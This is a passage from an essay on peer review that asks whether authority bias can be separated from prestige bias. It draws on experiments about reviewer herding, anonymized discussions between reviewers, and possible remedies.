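This prediction may not separate authority bias from prestige bias. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes experiments in which members of online groups could copy one another's answers. They relied least on prestige when they could see for free how successful each person had been. When that information was costly, they relied on prestige as much as when they had no other information. People therefore seem to use prestige as a substitute for information about competence, so an effect that shrinks when claims become checkable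 could be either bias. A prestige effect should stay the same only if people value prestige for its own sake.

The same paper reports a result that bears more directly on the match between expertise and topic. When members of established volunteer groups in Cornwall had to choose someone to answer bonus quiz questions for the group, they chose the person with the highest quiz score over the person the group most respected. Respect earned in a rowing club or chess club apparently did not carry over to general knowledge. A quiz has right answers, though, so reputation may have had less influence than it would over a judgement of a paper's importance.

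Researchers have only recently begun to test this distinction, even outside peer review. In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) noted that no experiment had explicitly addressed whether people's preference for learning from prestigious individuals is specific to a subject or general. Another study, with 10,195 participants in 24 countries, found that people believed meaningless statements more readily from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. This shows that the kind of authority can matter when a statement is impossible to check. But the study compared two kinds of authority without varying fame, and its participants were not reviewing research.

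No published experiment on peer review seems to have varied an author's fame and relevant expertise separately. The usual classification of such experiments does not draw attention to this gap. Boudreau's (2026) *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* sorts the influences on peer review into attributes of the submission, the author, the reviewers and the system, so an author's expertise, fame, country and employer all fall into one category.

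### Holding the rivals constant

Without such an experiment, researchers might try to separate expertise from fame statistically, using existing reviews and measures of both. The difficulty is that the two go together. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated effect increases by a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²).

If expertise and fame had a correlation of 0.8, a study would need 2.8 times as many reviews to be as precise as it would be if they were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, it would need 5.3 times as many. If citations measure fame well and expertise badly, the analysis will also attribute some of the effect of expertise to fame.

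Subtracting the known causes and attributing the rest to authority bias would not work either. For example, the preference for top institutions that Uchida could not explain may combine trust in expertise with a liking for prestige.

Confirmation bias is easier to hold constant. Experimenters could ask reviewers for their opinions on a question, then send them a paper that supports one answer, with or without an expert's name. If authority bias is distinct, the name should help the paper even when reviewers disagree with its conclusion.

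One might also expect reviewers who know little about a subject to defer most to the author. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, explain why testing this requires a comparison with blind review. They cite an experiment in which reviewers who could not see applicants' names gave harsher scores to proposals close to their own subject. Reviewers who work on more distant subjects may therefore be kinder to everyone, including authors they have never heard of.

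### When the authority is another reviewer

A reviewer can also defer to a fellow reviewer. If people give too much weight to anyone who seems to be an expert, the effect should appear in discussions between reviewers even when they don't know who wrote the paper.

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to score 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Applicants and reviewers were anonymous. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers, who were described either as "scientists with MESH terms like yours" (people who work on similar medical topics) or as "data science researchers". The experimenters had invented these scores and made them all higher or all lower than the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then change their score.

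Reviewers who saw others' scores changed their own in 47 per cent of cases, almost always towards the others' scores. Reviewers in a control group, who saw no other scores, never changed theirs. But the supposed expertise of the other reviewers made no difference. Reviewers changed their scores 46.5 per cent of the time when the other scores were attributed to medical scientists and 47.2 per cent when they were attributed to data scientists. They also responded about equally to reviewers from their own discipline and from the other one (a difference of 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 10).

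This looks more like respect for a unanimous group than deference to particular experts. But it is only weak evidence against authority bias, because both disciplines were relevant to the proposals and reviewers may not have noticed the label. A sharper contrast, such as "specialists in this disease" and "researchers in unrelated fields", would have been a stronger test.

The reviewers' own status did matter. The most cited tenth changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than others, after adjustment for rank, confidence and other factors. This firmness had no obvious justification, since their original scores were no closer to the other reviewers' average. In a real panel, it would give their opinions more weight even if nobody knew who they were, so eminent reviewers can dominate a decision without anyone deferring to them.

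Reviewers were also less likely to raise very low scores (24 per cent of the time) than to lower very high ones (64 per cent). Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied how other reviewers' higher and lower scores influenced 369 evaluators in two funding competitions, in *Conservatism Gets Funded*. This kind of influence depends on what the other reviewers thought of the proposal rather than on who they were.

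Another possibility is that people follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 ICML 2020 papers that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random half, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to contribute later. They reversed the order for the other half.

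The requests worked well enough for a fair test. The most positive reviewer opened 53 per cent of the discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. If people followed the opener, the conference should have accepted more papers in the first group. It accepted 21 per cent in the first group and 25 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is an advantage of about 1 percentage point for the first group. Since the requests changed who opened in only about 44 per cent of cases, the largest plausible benefit of a positive opening is roughly 2 points.

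Speaking first gave reviewers little or no extra influence. Stelmakh and colleagues chose the first speakers by the scores they had given rather than by their standing, so we can't tell from this whether a famous reviewer would have gained more.

The closest test of the influence of reviewers' standing took place at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which hid authors' names from all reviewers. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers could or could not see one another's names. They counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. For each paper with both kinds of reviewer, they checked whose original score was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest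 score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one.

| Whose score was closest to the decision | Reviewers' names shown | Reviewers' names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 50% | 40% |
| Junior reviewers only | 25% | 29% |
| Both | 25% | 31% |

Showing names widened the senior reviewers' lead from 11 to 26 percentage points (p = 0.04). The evidence is not strong. Senior reviewers happened to handle slightly more of the reviewing in the group with visible names, 63 per cent against 60. This difference accounts for roughly 2 or 3 points of the 15-point increase, but subtracting them would raise the p-value slightly above 0.05.

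Embarrassment does not seem to explain the result. Junior reviewers posted about as many comments whether or not names were visible, while senior reviewers posted fewer when they were. In a survey with 132 replies, reviewers in the two groups felt about equally comfortable giving their opinions. The organisers who oversaw the discussions could see reviewers' names in both groups, so their own respect for seniority cannot easily explain the difference. Perhaps junior reviewers still spoke but gave way sooner when names were visible.

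Seniority combines expertise with rank, so even a clear result would not separate authority from prestige. Nor would it prove a bias, because a professor may know more than a student, and Rastogi and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were better. But the trial suggests that deference can affect peer review even when nobody can see the author's name. Studies usually measure prestige bias through the names on manuscripts, so they would not detect this effect.

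Reputation may have more influence in grant panels, which often meet in person. In a survey of grant reviewers, *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, 71 per cent thought discussion was very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome. One wrote that "the stronger reviewer will prevail", which could mean the most eminent reviewer, but could equally mean the most stubborn or the best informed.

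### What different remedies would reveal

Hiding authors' names removes the cues for authority bias, prestige bias, affiliation bias and favouritism towards acquaintances all at once. If a gap between authors then narrows, the change is the sum of these effects, so it cannot show which bias was responsible. This may not matter to a journal that only wants fairer decisions.

Narrower remedies would be more informative. The table lists the effect each should have if the biases are distinct. Most of these predictions remain untested.

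| Remedy | Should reduce | Should mostly leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hide authors' names | Every bias based on the author's identity | Confirmation bias about the paper's claims |
| Describe authors' relevant experience without identifying them | Prestige bias, affiliation bias and favouritism | Authority bias |
| Require data, code and full methods | Authority bias about claims that were hard to check | Favouritism, and prestige valued for its own sake |
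| Exclude acquaintances and reviewers the authors suggested | Favouritism | Authority and prestige bias |
| Hide reviewers' names from one another | Deference to senior reviewers | Every bias based on the author's identity |

A "consider the opposite" exercise would test the case for lumping. An editor could ask reviewers to imagine that the paper came from an unknown laboratory and write down the objections they would raise. If this reduced every bias in the table, Oeberst and Imhoff's theory would gain support. General warnings about bias are less promising, because Oeberst and Imhoff cite many studies in which people knew about a bias and wanted to avoid it but still failed to correct for it. Those studies are also a reason to doubt the awareness training that the Catalogue of Bias recommends.

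Describing authors' experience without naming them would come closest to separating authority from prestige. An editor might tell reviewers only that "one author has used this technique in ten earlier studies". If that sentence raised scores as much as a famous name did, fame itself would add little. Authority would be a poor explanation of the name's effect if only the name raised scores. The editor would have to word the description carefully, because reviewers in a small field might recognize the author from it.
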